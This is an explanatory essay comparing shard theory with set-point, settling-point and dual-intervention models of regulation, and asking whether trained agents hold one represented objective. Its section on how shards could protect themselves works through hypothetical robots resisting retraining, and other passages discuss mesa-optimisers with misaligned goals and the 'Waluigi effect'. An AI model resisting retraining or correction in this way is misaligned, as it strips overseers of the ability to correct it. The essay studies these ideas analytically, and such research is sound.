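If we apply the general model to an agent, each factor is something that activates a heuristic, the responsiveness is the heuristic's strength, and the sum is the outcome of the bidding. The child's thirst is compensated because drinking reduces it, while the aunt's presence is uncompensated because she stays however much the child drinks. Thirst can then keep the child about equally well hydrated from day to day, even if none of her heuristics refers to a level of hydration. But what a simulated person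 eats never changes their responsiveness, so the model describes an agent that has finished learning.

In the laboratory, how good food tastes has a large effect on how much people eat. In De Castro's diary data, it accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation in meal size, apparently because people mostly choose food they like. Anyone measuring bids could be misled in a similar way, because a heuristic that has a large effect when an experimenter varies one thing at a time may matter little in the situations an agent usually meets.

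### Rules for combining bids

Pope and Turner gave no rule for combining bids, but others have proposed some. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each subagent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, which are high for the outcomes it favours. To combine subagents, they multiply the logarithms of each subagent's probabilities by its weight, add up the results for each outcome, and convert the totals back into probabilities.

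Pooling with logarithms fits how most networks choose among options. They give each option a score, called a *logit*, and the *softmax* function makes each option's probability proportional to *e* raised to its score. If several parts of a network each add something to the scores, the result is exactly this kind of pooling.

Suppose a child can fetch juice, go to the toy box, or take a toy to the kitchen and have juice there. A juice subagent gives these plans probabilities of 60, 5 and 35 per cent, and a toy subagent gives them 5, 60 and 35. When the two are pooled with equal weights, the child takes the toy to the kitchen half the time and chooses each of the other plans a quarter of the time. The joint plan does best, although neither subagent ranks it first, because each gives the other's top plan such a low probability. Pope and Turner wanted joint plans to be able to win in this way,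 which they can't do in the lamprey.

However, other subagents fit the same behaviour equally well. If one subagent has probabilities of 40, 20 and 40 per cent and another has 14, 29 and 57 per cent, they also pool to 25, 25 and 50 per cent. The earlier pair conflicts sharply and this pair hardly disagrees, but nobody could tell them apart from what the child does. Lee and colleagues prove that any set of non-zero probabilities can be split into any number of different subagents from two upwards. So being able to describe a network as a coalition is no evidence that it contains one. Lee and colleagues accept this, and say that their subagents need not correspond to any identifiable circuit.

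*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, a less formal proposal, starts from the complaint that nobody could attach numbers to shard theory's concepts. Its example is an agent with one shard for eating doughnuts and another for being thin, each of which gets a number of bids in each context.

| Context | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
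| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Unremarkable room | 1 | 1 |

The proposal doesn't say how to combine bids when several contexts apply at once, so the numbers in the table aren't enough to predict what the agent will do. Suppose there is a mirror in the room and a doughnut in each of two neighbouring rooms. If the bids add, the thinness shard wins by 12 to 11. If they multiply, the doughnut shard wins by 25 to 10. If the second doughnut has no further effect after the first, the thinness shard wins under either rule.

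Adding and multiplying may be compatible, since adding to logits multiplies odds. The proposal lacks a scale for bids. It also leaves open whether shards can take account of each other's plans or commit to agreements, and despite its title, it doesn't work out an equilibrium between them.

One suggested experiment would train an agent in a grid of rooms, with a reward of 1 for eating a doughnut and a penalty of 10 several steps later, and then look for bids that explain its moves. In the discussion below the proposal, one participant says it would count against a shard model of a particular agent if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicted what the agent does, or if the only function that worked amounted to a list of every possible situation with the agent's move beside it. This is a sensible standard, because such a list would explain nothing. But the same discussion treats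 shards as fairly far-sighted maximisers of expected utility, which is hard to reconcile with Pope and Turner's bacteria.

### One total and many ways to divide it

The slow balance has a weaker basis in physiology. Body fat is a store, so physics guarantees that a surplus raises its level and that a higher level drains faster, as in the lake model. Nothing comparable guarantees that the strengths of heuristics will settle. Reward doesn't flow out of one heuristic and into another, so one can double in strength while the others stay the same. Keeping a strong heuristic also takes no more resources than keeping a weak one. Whether the strengths settle, and where, depends on the training procedure.

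Engineers often build a leak into training by using *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If reinforcement adds 0.02 to a heuristic's strength at each step and decay removes 1 per cent of the current strength, the strength settles at 2, where gain equals loss. As with the lake, this level results from the balance, and the number 2 appears nowhere in the program. The example is too simple, though, because reinforcement updates usually shrink as the agent comes to expect the reward.

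Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner built that shrinkage into a rule they published in 1972, to explain how animals learn that cues such as lights and tones predict food. As Navarro, in *RW1972*, sets it out, the animal's expectation is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes:

change in strength = learning rate × (*λ* − sum of strengths present)

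Here *λ* (lambda) is the total strength that the outcome can support, say 1 for food and 0 for no food. Each cue has its own learning rate, but the error in the brackets is the same for all cues.

Suppose a light has a learning rate of 0.3 and a tone has a rate of 0.1, and the two always appear together and are always followed by food. On the first trial the error is 1, so the light gains 0.3 and the tone 0.1. The total is now 0.4 and the error 0.6, so on the next trial they gain 0.18 and 0.06. The light always gains three times as much as the tone, and they end at 0.75 and 0.25.

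If the animal first trains on the light alone for ten trials, the light's strength reaches 0.97. That leaves an error of 0.03 when the tone is added, and the tone's strength never gets above 0.01. Psychologists call this *blocking*, and Leon Kamin had found it in animals a few years before the rule appeared. If instead each cue first reaches full strength alone, then when they appear together the animal expects twice as much food as it gets. Both cues then lose strength, and the light loses more because its strength changes faster.

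| Training history | Light | Tone | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Together from the start | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Light alone for ten trials, then together | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Each alone to full strength, then together | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

The rule doesn't conserve associative strength as energy is conserved, although the science news site Technology Networks describes it as distributing a fixed amount of strength among the cues. In the last row, the two strengths add up to 2 before the cues are presented together and to 1 afterwards, and nothing gains the strength they lose.

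The rule therefore combines the two kinds of control. It has a set point for the total, because learning corrects any difference between the total and *λ*, but the split depends on history. Suppose someone could directly cut the light's strength from 0.75 to 0.35 in an animal from the first row. Further training would bring the total back to 1, but with the light at 0.65 and the tone at 0.35.

The set point here governs how much food the animal learns to expect. It doesn't specify what the animal should pursue, so it also isn't the represented objective denied in shard theory.

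Blocking is one way to understand the argument about reward that Turner later withdrew. If an agent's heuristics about juice already predict the reward before the agent learns what reward is, the prediction error is close to zero, and thoughts of reward gain almost no strength. A language model knows the concept of reward from the start, so it is more like an animal that hears the tone from the first trial.

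Rescorla and Wagner wrote their rule for conditioning, but it also describes the simplest kind of value learning in machines, where a program predicts reward as a weighted sum of fixed features. The rule shows that the total prediction can be fixed even when its division among the features is arbitrary. This is a reason to look for the same thing in deep networks, but the rule can't establish that it happens there, because a deep network's features change during training and one update can alter behaviour in many situations at once.

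### When competition leaves a mixture

The light and the tone can both keep some strength because the animal doesn't have to choose between them. But an agent can't take two different actions at the same time.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse a learner that faces the same choice again and again and has one adjustable logit for each option. It learns by policy gradient, as REINFORCE does, but with the exact gradient instead of random samples. Each update is

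change in logit = step size × option's probability × (option's reward − average reward)

If two options have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and start equally likely, the average reward is 0.95, so the better option's logit rises and the other's falls. When the better option reaches a probability of 99 per cent, the average is 0.999, which is still below 1, so its logit keeps rising. With a step size of 0.4, the better option takes about 170 updates to reach 90 per cent, 1,350 to reach 99 per cent and 12,700 to reach 99.9. Mei and colleagues prove that the best option's probability always converges to 1, and that the remaining loss of reward shrinks only in proportion to one over the number of updates. The worse option therefore disappears slowly rather than settling at a modest share.

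This slowness can make a learner look settled when it is still changing. In another example, the rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the learner initially puts a 94 per cent probability on the worst option. If the best option starts at 5 per cent and the middle one at 1 per cent, the learner is close to the optimum after 100 updates. If those two probabilities are swapped, it first moves to the middle option and needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

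A mixture of choices lasts only if something counteracts the drift toward a single option. Many engineers add an *entropy bonus*, extra reward for keeping the choice unpredictable. Entropy is highest when all options are equally likely and zero when one is certain. If the bonus has weight *T* (Mei and colleagues write *τ*), the learner settles into choosing each option with probability proportional to exp(reward/*T*). For two options with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and *T* = 0.1, the ratio of the probabilities is *e*, about 2.72, so the learner chooses the better option 73 per cent of the time. If *T* is 0.05, it chooses the better option 88 per cent of the time.

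The shares settle there because the bonus is larger for less probable options. Each option's effective value is its reward minus *T* times the logarithm of its probability. At 73 and 27 per cent, the bonus adds 0.031 to the better option and 0.131 to the worse one. Both then have an effective value of 1.031, so the shares stop changing.

The 73 per cent share is a settling point in the full sense. The figure appears nowhere in the program, and the learner approaches it from any starting shares. Mei and colleagues prove that the approach is exponential, as it is for the lake. The formula for the resting level also matches the one in Wirtshafter and Davis's model of body weight. Geary (2018), in *Jack Davis and David Wirtshafter on Settling Points and Parsimony*, gives the resting weight in that model as *s*/*h*, the stimulus to eat divided by the strength of the feedback from body weight.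 In the learner, the gap between the two logits comes to rest at the gap in reward divided by *T*. In both models, the resting level doubles if the drive doubles and halves if the opposition doubles. Geary notes that a set point is an input to a system while a settling point is an output. In the learner, the rewards and *T* are inputs and the 73 per cent is an output.

Still, an option that keeps a share of the choices isn't yet a shard, because this learner chooses at random in a single situation, while shard theory holds that different situations activate different heuristics. The mixture also lasts only as long as the bonus does. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) points out that a constant bonus stops the policy from ever becoming deterministic, and therefore from reaching the optimum. Mei and colleagues discuss switching the bonus off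 after a first stage or reducing it gradually. Either way, the minority option would fade out if training went on long enough.

Developers who fine-tune language models often use a penalty, related to this bonus, for departing from the original model. In the simple two-option case, each option settles at a share proportional to its starting share times exp(reward/*T*). If the better option starts at 10 per cent, it settles at only 23 per cent with the same reward gap and *T*. The training procedure has to keep the original model's probabilities to calculate the penalty, so this system does have a stored reference, but it sits outside the network and matters only during training.

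Lee and colleagues derive a side effect of staying close to the old behaviour. If training gives a benevolent subagent more weight but the combined probabilities must stay almost the same, then some opposed subagent must also gain weight, unless other subagents on the benevolent side lose some. They offer this as a mechanism for the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful seems to make a hostile persona easier to bring out. The theorem assumes the subagents exist, so it can't show that a real network contains a hostile one.

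Mixtures can also survive without any bonus. One cause is diminishing returns. A robot that vacuumed only the kitchen would find less and less dirt there while the hall got dirtier, so it does better by dividing its time. Another is that heuristics may never meet. If the robot finds dirt only in the kitchen and its dock only in the hall, vacuuming and docking don't compete, and each can become certain in its own place. Shard theory relies mostly on this kind of mixture. Mei and colleagues' results for many situations fit it well, since the best action becomes certain in each situation separately, as long as training covers all of them. In a situation that training leaves out, their learner receives no gradient and keeps whatever tendency it started with. (Their learner has a separate number for every action in every situation. A deep network would carry something over from similar situations.)

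Diminishing returns produced a mixture of choices in a pigeon experiment that Richard Herrnstein reported in 1961. The pigeons could peck at two keys. Food became available on each key after unpredictable intervals and stayed available until the next peck on that key. The pigeons divided their pecks in roughly the same proportion as the food they got, so a key that supplied two-thirds of the food received about two-thirds of the pecks. This is the *matching law*. Herrnstein later explained it by *melioration*, in which the animal shifts towards whichever option currently yields more food per response. Pecking a key more often barely increases the food it supplies, so the food per peck falls, and the shifting stops when both keys yield the same amount per peck. The 2-to-1 split is then a settling point. If each peck instead has a fixed chance of producing food, extra pecks don't lower the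 return, and melioration ends with every peck on the better key, as in the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9.

Melioration can also settle at a point where the animal earns less than it could. Let *x* be the share of recent choices that went to option A, and suppose that A pays 4 − 3*x* and B pays 3 − 3*x*. A always pays 1 more than B at any given moment, so the animal drifts towards choosing A every time and ends up earning 1 per choice, whereas always choosing B would have earned it 3. An agent that represented maximising its long-run earnings as its objective would choose B, provided it understood the payoffs, but an agent whose objective was the next payoff would choose A.

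### When the weights stop changing

A brain keeps learning for life, but developers usually fix a network's weights before they release it, which stops the slow balance. The network is then like a lake with no rain and a sealed outlet, which stays at its current level but would also stay at any other level someone pumped it to. If an engineer edits a deployed network to weaken one of its heuristics, no training is running that could strengthen that heuristic again. A dieter's weight, by contrast, recovers even under the passive model once the person eats normally.

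The main limit of the analogy is that "settling point" can describe something happening now in a person or a network still in training, but not in a network with fixed weights. There it can only describe how the heuristics got their strengths, and only if training went on long enough for those strengths to settle. The learner that spent thousands of updates on the wrong option is a reason not to assume that it did. If the developer resumes training, the slow balance resumes too, but under whatever rewards then apply, which may lead to different strengths.

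The fast balance continues in a deployed network, and so does any feedback that runs through the world. A robot with fixed weights might have one heuristic for exploring and another for returning to its dock, with the second becoming more active as the battery runs down. Its charge will stay within a range and recover after someone drains the battery, for much the same reason that de Castro's simulated person held a steady body weight with fixed responsiveness. Feedback can also run through a network's own inputs, as when a language model's earlier text changes which heuristics are active later. Someone who disturbs a deployed agent and watches it return to its old behaviour may therefore have changed only its situation, not the strengths of its heuristics.

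## The case for one represented objective, and for a balance that turns into one

Either a balance among heuristics or a single stored objective can keep an agent's behaviour steady. Some researchers expect training to produce the stored objective directly, at least on hard enough tasks. Others think that agents start out much as shard theory describes and develop a single objective as they become more capable.

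### Search that a network learns

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an *optimiser* as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A training procedure is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. If it produces a network that is also an optimiser, they call the network a *mesa-optimiser* (from the Greek for "below", the counterpart of "meta") and its objective a *mesa-objective*.

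This definition depends on what happens inside a system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, which a perfect observer would infer from the system's actions alone. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, if only a trivial one that assigns 1 to whatever the cap does and 0 to anything else.

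Hubinger and colleagues give TreeQN as an example of a network that searches. It is based on *Q-learning*, in which an agent learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring and then picks the action with the highest estimate. TreeQN calculates these estimates by looking ahead through a tree of possible moves. Its designers built the search in, but other researchers had shown that networks with memory can learn optimisation procedures in training. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think a network could learn to search like this without anyone intending it.

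Some tasks do not require search. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the part of the same work that deals with this question, gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which a few simple rules can play perfectly. Finding a charging dock is harder if the robot has to do it in many different flats. If the floor is a 10 by 10 grid, with either a wall or a gap between each pair of neighbouring squares, there are 180 boundaries and therefore 2¹⁸⁰ possible floor plans, or about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴. No network could memorise a route for each, but a few lines of code can find the shortest path on any of them, given a map and a test for whether a square contains the dock.

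A network has limited capacity, and training tends to favour simple solutions over complicated ones that score equally well. So a general search with a short objective should have an advantage over a long list of rules when tasks are varied. It should also work better under distribution shift, because the agent calculates each action from its objective instead of reusing a rule that happened to work in training.

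That advantage depends on the agent knowing its options, what each would lead to, and how good the results would be. A robot with a correct map knows all of this, but someone who has just started a new job knows very little of it and may do better by copying a colleague. If the robot's map is wrong, even a thorough search can produce a route that is blocked by a wall.

Hubinger and colleagues also offer humans as an analogy, though only an evocative one. Evolution gave plants only heuristics, whereas people can plan, and so can do things that are completely new from evolution's standpoint, such as building computers. This suggests that a selection process can produce planners. But Hubinger and colleagues' version of the analogy assumes that the human brain stores an objective function, which Pope and Turner deny, so people are a disputed example of a mesa-optimiser.

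An argument for search doesn't establish that a system will have one objective, because the same path-finding procedure works just as well when its goal is an input. A robot could use the same few lines of code to search for the dock when its battery is low and for dirt when it is full. The code is short because both tasks share the search, and shards that share a planner get the same benefit. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they are assuming search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives. They consider the assumption reasonable but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

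### Money pumps

Perhaps the losses from inconsistency are large enough to push an agent toward combining its goals. An agent with one shard for doughnuts and another for being thin will pay a coin to swap a gym pass for a doughnut voucher when it is near a doughnut, and another coin to swap back when it is near a mirror. A trader who leads it back and forth collects two coins a lap, so after ten laps the agent has lost 20 coins and is holding the gym pass it started with. Philosophers and economists call this a *money pump*.

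In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a single utility function. People who expect unified agents often use this theorem to argue that a capable agent will maximise a utility function, because it won't let others exploit it and so its preferences will become consistent.

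The theorem shows only that an agent chooses as if it had a utility function, not how it makes those choices. Many well-coordinated heuristics could produce the same choices without a stored utility function, just as a body's weight can follow the same path with or without a stored target. Even if researchers find that language models have very consistent preferences, they will need other evidence to show what produces the consistency.

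An agent can also avoid the pump without having a single ranking. Suppose the doughnut-and-thinness agent accepts a swap only if neither shard objects. It won't trade the gym pass for the voucher because the thinness shard objects, and it won't trade the voucher for the pass because the doughnut shard objects, so no trader can lead it in a circle. The agent isn't indifferent between the two. An indifferent agent would give up the voucher for the pass plus a coin, but this one refuses because the coin has no value to the doughnut shard. Its preferences are incomplete, so no utility function can represent them.

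But these vetoes protect the agent only if both shards are active at every trade. In shard theory, a shard may be inactive when a decision affects what it steers towards. Context-dependence therefore leaves an agent open to exploitation, and a defender of shard theory has to explain what limits the damage.

Training would limit some of this inconsistency. A robot that keeps turning back between the kitchen and the hall wastes its battery and scores badly, so updates would weaken its tendency to turn back. They might merge the robot's goals, but one extra heuristic against turning back would be enough. This pressure removes inconsistencies that reduce reward in training and leaves the others. It becomes stronger as an agent faces more varied tasks and more competent opponents, which is the best reason to expect more capable agents to be more consistent.

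Turner doesn't think the theorems imply a global target. He sees utility as closer to a contextual yardstick for making trade-offs, such as between eating ice cream and making diamonds when both opportunities come up. He considers it a further, invalid step to infer that a smart agent searches everywhere for whatever maximises a utility function.

### Agents that calculate with reward

Some agents, such as TreeQN, use predicted reward when they choose actions, and Turner limited his argument about reward to methods that adjust a policy directly. Many reinforcement learning systems also train a *critic*, a network that predicts future reward, alongside the policy. Often the critic is used only to calculate updates, and the finished agent doesn't need it. But if an agent kept its critic and used it to compare the predicted results of its plans, it would grade every plan by predicted reward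 in every context, and so would have a represented objective. It has been argued that people have good critics of this sort, and that a reflective agent with one could work out what its rewards have in common and start to aim at that.

An ordinary Q-learner is a less clear case. It stores or calculates a number for each action in each situation, such as 0.8 for turning left at the sofa and 0.3 for turning right, and bases every choice on these numbers. They are all on the same scale, but they don't describe what earns the reward. If the dock moves after training, the estimate for turning left at the sofa stays at 0.8. Such an agent could be a large collection of heuristics scored on a common scale. It would contain a represented objective only if it predicted outcomes and then graded them.

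### A set point in a learning agent

Keramati and Gutkin developed a model of animal learning in which the target is explicit. They wanted to connect two systems in the brain: the hypothalamus, which helps to keep temperature, blood sugar and similar variables within limits, and the circuits that learn from reward. In Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, an animal's internal state at time *t* is a list of numbers, *H*ₜ = (*h*₁,ₜ, …, *h*ₙ,ₜ), one for each regulated variable. The set point *H\** is a second list, with the ideal value of each. The *drive* is a measure of the distance between the two:

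*D*(*H*ₜ) = (Σᵢ |*h*ᵢ\* − *h*ᵢ,ₜ|ᵃ)^(1/*b*)

The constants *a* and *b* determine how steeply drive grows with deviation (the original calls them *n* and *m*). If an outcome changes the internal state by *K*ₜ, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

*r* = *D*(*H*ₜ) − *D*(*H*ₜ + *K*ₜ)

With one variable and *a* = 2*b*, the drive is the square of the deviation. An animal whose blood sugar is 20 units below its set point then has a drive of 400. Food that adds 10 units reduces the drive to 100, for a reward of 300. An identical second portion brings the animal to its set point, for a reward of 100, and a third takes it past the set point, for a reward of −100.

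Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this reward also minimises its deviation from the set point, provided that it discounts the future, meaning that it gives less weight to rewards that come later. The reason is easiest to see in discrete steps. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by *γ*, which is less than 1, the total reward is

Σ *γ*ᵗ(*D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁) = *D*₀ − (1 − *γ*)(*D*₁ + *γD*₂ + *γ*²*D*₃ + …)

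The animal can't change *D*₀, its drive at the start, so it gets the most reward by keeping the later drives low. Without discounting, the intermediate drives would cancel, and the total reward would depend only on the first and last drives. An animal whose drive went from 20 to 100 to 0 would earn 20 in total, the same as one whose drive went from 20 to 10 to 0, even though a drive of 100 might kill the first animal. With *γ* = 0.9, the first path earns 10 and the second earns 19.

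The model combines hunger, thirst and temperature into one number, so a single objective can cover many needs. An agent that pursues several things may therefore still have a single objective.

But in this model the set point is part of the rule that calculates reward, and what the animal learns from that reward may be different. Alcohol lowers body temperature. In one experiment, animals received an injection of alcohol every day after a distinctive cue, and over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue but no alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learns to warm itself on the cue because doing so reduces the later deviation from the set point. When no alcohol comes, the same habit moves its temperature away from the set point. The animal seems to have learned to warm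 up when it gets the cue, which is much like one of Pope and Turner's heuristics.

If the set point *H\** changed, a learner with fixed habits would therefore carry on as before until new rewards changed the habits, because it doesn't use *H\** when choosing. A planner would change its choices immediately if it chose by predicting each outcome's effect on its body and using *H\** to calculate the resulting drive.

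### How a planner might compile heuristics into a goal

Several researchers accept that agents begin as a balance of competing heuristics but argue that they don't stay that way. Thane Ruthenis describes one way an agent could change in *Value Formation*, which follows an imaginary agent from a bundle of heuristics to a superintelligent mesa-optimiser.

At first, each heuristic uses only the information it needs. The agent then develops a shared world model, because pooling that information improves predictions. For example, the presence of a cat affects how likely a mouse is to be there. The agent also develops a planner that can work towards any goal. But training has not made the heuristics readable to the planner, which receives only urges from them and has to infer what the urges are for.

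Someone camping in an unfamiliar forest hears a crunching noise at night and is instantly alert, without knowing why. Later, she reflects and realises that this reaction protects her from ambush by predators. Now that "avoid ambush" is an explicit goal, she can also look out for strange smells, avoid camping beside a noisy waterfall, and warn her child. From "avoid ambush" and "run from a fight you can't win", she can then infer the broader goal of avoiding death. Ruthenis expects a sufficiently advanced agent to continue this process until one goal covers everything its heuristics were doing.

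That goal need not be simple. An agent with a shard for diamonds and a shard for ice cream would settle on how much ice cream a diamond is worth, and then pursue the weighted sum of the two. Some heuristics are harder to include because they are only if-then patterns, with no preferred outcome to add to the sum.

Ruthenis argues that training pushes agents towards a single objective because a unified agent is better at getting reward in new environments. An agent that represented the reward function could work out whatever heuristics a new environment required, whereas a fixed collection of heuristics might fail there. Ruthenis concedes that training has no gradual path to writing the reward function into the agent, but argues that it can favour agents that work out what their own heuristics tend to achieve and then pursue that. The resulting goal would resemble the reward function without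 matching it, so the agent would be unified but misaligned.

One version of the model closely resembles physiological regulation. Each heuristic becomes more active the further the world is from some target value, and the planner tries to minimise the total activation. This total has the same form as Keramati and Gutkin's drive. The agent would begin with a balance and end up with a list of set points and one number for its distance from them. Turner accepted that activation might tend to grow with distance but saw no reason why it always would. Ruthenis replied that the argument requires only that shards prefer some states of the world to others.

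Turner mainly objects to the reasoning about what training would favour. Even if an agent of a certain design would score well, a series of small updates might not produce it. He also doesn't see why heuristics would lose control to the planner. He thinks the planner probably develops from machinery that the heuristics already share, so broad shards such as "go home" or "make people happy" could keep directing it, and could work in new environments without merging. Ruthenis agrees that heuristics may have controlled the planner at first, but expects the planner's interpretation of them to eventually override them. For example, a camper who is certain that the forest has no predators dismisses her fear of a noise.

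The example shows that a planner can overrule a heuristic, but it doesn't show that the planner has a goal of its own. The camper might ignore her fear because she wants to sleep, and wanting to sleep could be another shard. To support Ruthenis, we would need a case in which the compiled goal won although no active shard favoured it. Ruthenis claims that training makes advanced agents inclined to unify their goals, not that the shards themselves would want to merge. So far this claim rests on the supposed advantages of being unified rather than on observations of agents unifying their goals.

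Another difficulty is that the same urges fit many goals. Staying alert at night helps people avoid death, but it also helps them avoid pain or protect their families. Much of Nate Soares's 2022 critique *Contra shard theory*, a reply to Turner's proposal for training an AI to value diamonds, rests on a related worry. Soares argued that what the AI's shards became after it reflected would depend very sensitively on how it resolved conflicts among them. Someone who notices that she helps only the children she can see might decide to help distant ones too, or might conclude that she never cared about children as much as she thought. This worry counts less against shard theory's account of how values form than against the hope that well-formed values will survive reflection.

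Richard Ngo's *value systematisation* is a more gradual version of unification. An agent may come to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. In *Value systematization*, Ngo compares this to a change in beliefs, when physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. A person who values keeping promises, telling the truth and returning lost wallets might come to see all three as cases of respecting other people, and later find that respect requires something none of the three did.

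The analogy makes unification seem natural, but values can't be tested against observations the way beliefs can. General relativity replaced Newton's theory because it also predicted observations that Newton's got wrong. Values may be under the same pressure towards simplicity, but no observation shows that "respect others" is the correct generalisation of someone's habits and "avoid getting into trouble" is the wrong one. The process Ngo describes could also stop at many points before it produces a single objective. For example, an agent could systematise its values about honesty and its values about food and never combine the two.

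### A steering system with explicit goals

Another view, from neuroscience, is that shard theory is about right for simple reinforcement learners, whose behaviour is a collection of learned habits, but leaves out the *executive function* that capable agents need. Executive function is people's ability to hold a goal in mind and direct attention and action towards it, as when a student keeps listening to a lecture while her phone is buzzing. Neuroscientists distinguish this goal-directed attention from the kind that a sudden noise captures, and in 2002 Maurizio Corbetta and Gordon Shulman associated it with a separate network of brain regions. If a general AI needs a similar system, or if developers add one, explicit goals will govern much of what it does.

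Developers might well do this, whatever reinforcement produces by itself. But a steering system can hold different goals at different times. At ten o'clock the student's goal is to follow the lecture, and at one it is to find lunch. Something has to choose which goal the system holds, and shards could do that by bidding. Such a system would amount to a represented objective only if all its goals served one further goal that stayed the same.

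### How shards could protect themselves

An agent with one objective has a clear reason to resist retraining, because it can predict that a successor with a different objective will do less to achieve the present one. Shard theorists predict similar behaviour for a different reason, as with the tidying robot that leaves its reward button alone. In general, a shard that can use the planner will bid against any plan that, according to the world model, would leave the agent caring less about what the shard steers towards.

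The two routes lead to different patterns of resistance. A robot might have a tidiness shard of strength 5, a company shard of strength 3 and an exploration shard of strength 2. These numbers are invented, since shard theory has no scale for shard strength. If the robot's owner proposes an update that would remove the tidiness shard and strengthen the exploration shard, the bids are 5 against and 2 in favour, and the robot resists. If the update would instead remove the exploration shard and strengthen the tidiness shard, the bids are 5 in favour and 2 against, and the robot accepts the update.

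If the three values instead had fixed weights of 5, 3 and 2 in a single objective, a successor with any other weights would sometimes choose differently, and its choices could be worse by the present weights but never better. A robot with this objective has a reason to resist both updates, unless one of them brings some other benefit. The shard-based robot's resistance would also depend on the setting, because the tidiness shard might make no bid if the owner raised the matter in a room where nothing activated it.

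Pope and Turner didn't work out this contrast, but it follows from letting each shard bid for what it steers towards. So resistance to retraining doesn't by itself show that an agent has one objective. Observing which changes an agent resists, and in which situations, would be more informative.

### The dual intervention point

Physiologists also have a mixed account, but of a different kind. In 2011, Speakman and colleagues discussed the *dual intervention point* model as an alternative to both the set point and the settling point. In this model, the body has a lower and an upper limit for fatness, and it strongly resists further loss below the lower limit and further gain above the upper one. Between the limits is a range that Speakman and Elmquist (2022), in *Obesity*, call a "zone of indifference", where physiology does not regulate fatness and the environment determines most of the change.

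The equations for body weight can be adapted to this. As before, each kilogram uses *k* = 12/70 MJ a day and the controller has a gain of 3*k*, but the controller now acts only below 65 kg or above 80 kg. It measures the error from whichever limit the weight has crossed. The food column gives what the person would eat without the controller's correction.

| Food per day | No target | One target, 70 kg | Limits of 65 and 80 kg |
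| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 MJ | 52.5 kg | 65.6 kg | 61.9 kg |
| 12 MJ | 70 kg | 70 kg | 70 kg |
| 13 MJ | 75.8 kg | 71.5 kg | 75.8 kg |
| 15 MJ | 87.5 kg | 74.4 kg | 81.9 kg |

With 13 MJ a day, the person with two limits gains exactly as much as the person with no target. With 9 MJ or 15 MJ, the controller opposes most of the weight change beyond a limit. Someone who tested only small changes in diet would conclude that the person with two limits had no target, while someone who tested only large changes would probably conclude that there was one.

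Speakman and Elmquist think this pattern fits experience better than a single set point. Americans gain 0.3 to 0.5 kg on average over the winter holidays and don't lose it afterwards, yet people who lose a few kilograms on a diet become very hungry. Responses to the hormone leptin show the same asymmetry. When leptin falls, animals eat more and expend less energy, but extra leptin has only a modest effect on people and mice that already have enough. Researchers who assume a set point have to explain this weak response as a fault, which they call "leptin resistance". If falling leptin mainly signals that fat is near the lower limit, the weak response is to be expected.

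The two limits are independent because different dangers could have produced them. Too little fat puts an animal at risk of starvation, illness and infertility, while too much makes it easier for predators to catch. Speakman and Elmquist suggest that once our ancestors had largely escaped predators, random mutations could shift the upper limit without doing much harm. The limit would then have settled at different levels in different people, which could explain why plentiful food makes only some of them obese.

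The lower limit has better support than the upper one. *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation* says that nobody knows how the body keeps weight below an upper limit. The model also has two adjustable limits instead of the older theory's one target. It can therefore fit more patterns of weight change, which makes its good fit to holiday weight gain weaker evidence. Defenders of the set point have moved towards the two-limit model. *Metabolic and appetitive regulation of adipocyte mass during treatment of obesity* describes a set point as a narrow range rather than a single value, so a large part of the remaining disagreement is about how wide the range is.

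The matter is still open. Speakman and Hall, in *Models of body weight and fatness regulation*, list seven competing models. In 2025, Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues compared two of them, the set point and the dual intervention point, in a review for *Nature Reviews Endocrinology*. According to a summary by Pennington Biomedical (2026), the research centre behind the review, researchers still need to test rigorously which of the two applies to people. They also don't know whether the body protects its fat, muscle, stored carbohydrate or the energy supply of its cells.

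The review identifies a promising test: the two models predict different responses to prolonged fasting and overfeeding in people of low and high body weight. If each person has one target and is close to it, thin and heavy people should both resist weight change in either direction. If there are two limits, a thin person near the lower one should resist losing weight during fasting much more than gaining it during overfeeding, and a heavy person near the upper one should do the opposite.

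An agent could be built on the same plan. A robot could divide its time between vacuuming and exploring according to whatever activates its heuristics, but always return to its dock when the battery falls below 10 per cent and always stop if its motor gets too hot. It would store and defend two thresholds, neither of which refers to the other, and have no objective that ranks the states in between. Ruthenis and Ngo describe agents that begin as a balance among heuristics and later become unified. In this robot, competing heuristics would control behaviour in most situations and fixed thresholds in a few, and nothing in the design would make that change with time or capability.

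### Where the accounts disagree

These researchers all accept that a trained agent can have goals, plan for them and act to protect them. They disagree about whether one represented objective governs its choices in every context, so that the agent ranks the same expected outcomes the same way whatever it has just seen or thought about.

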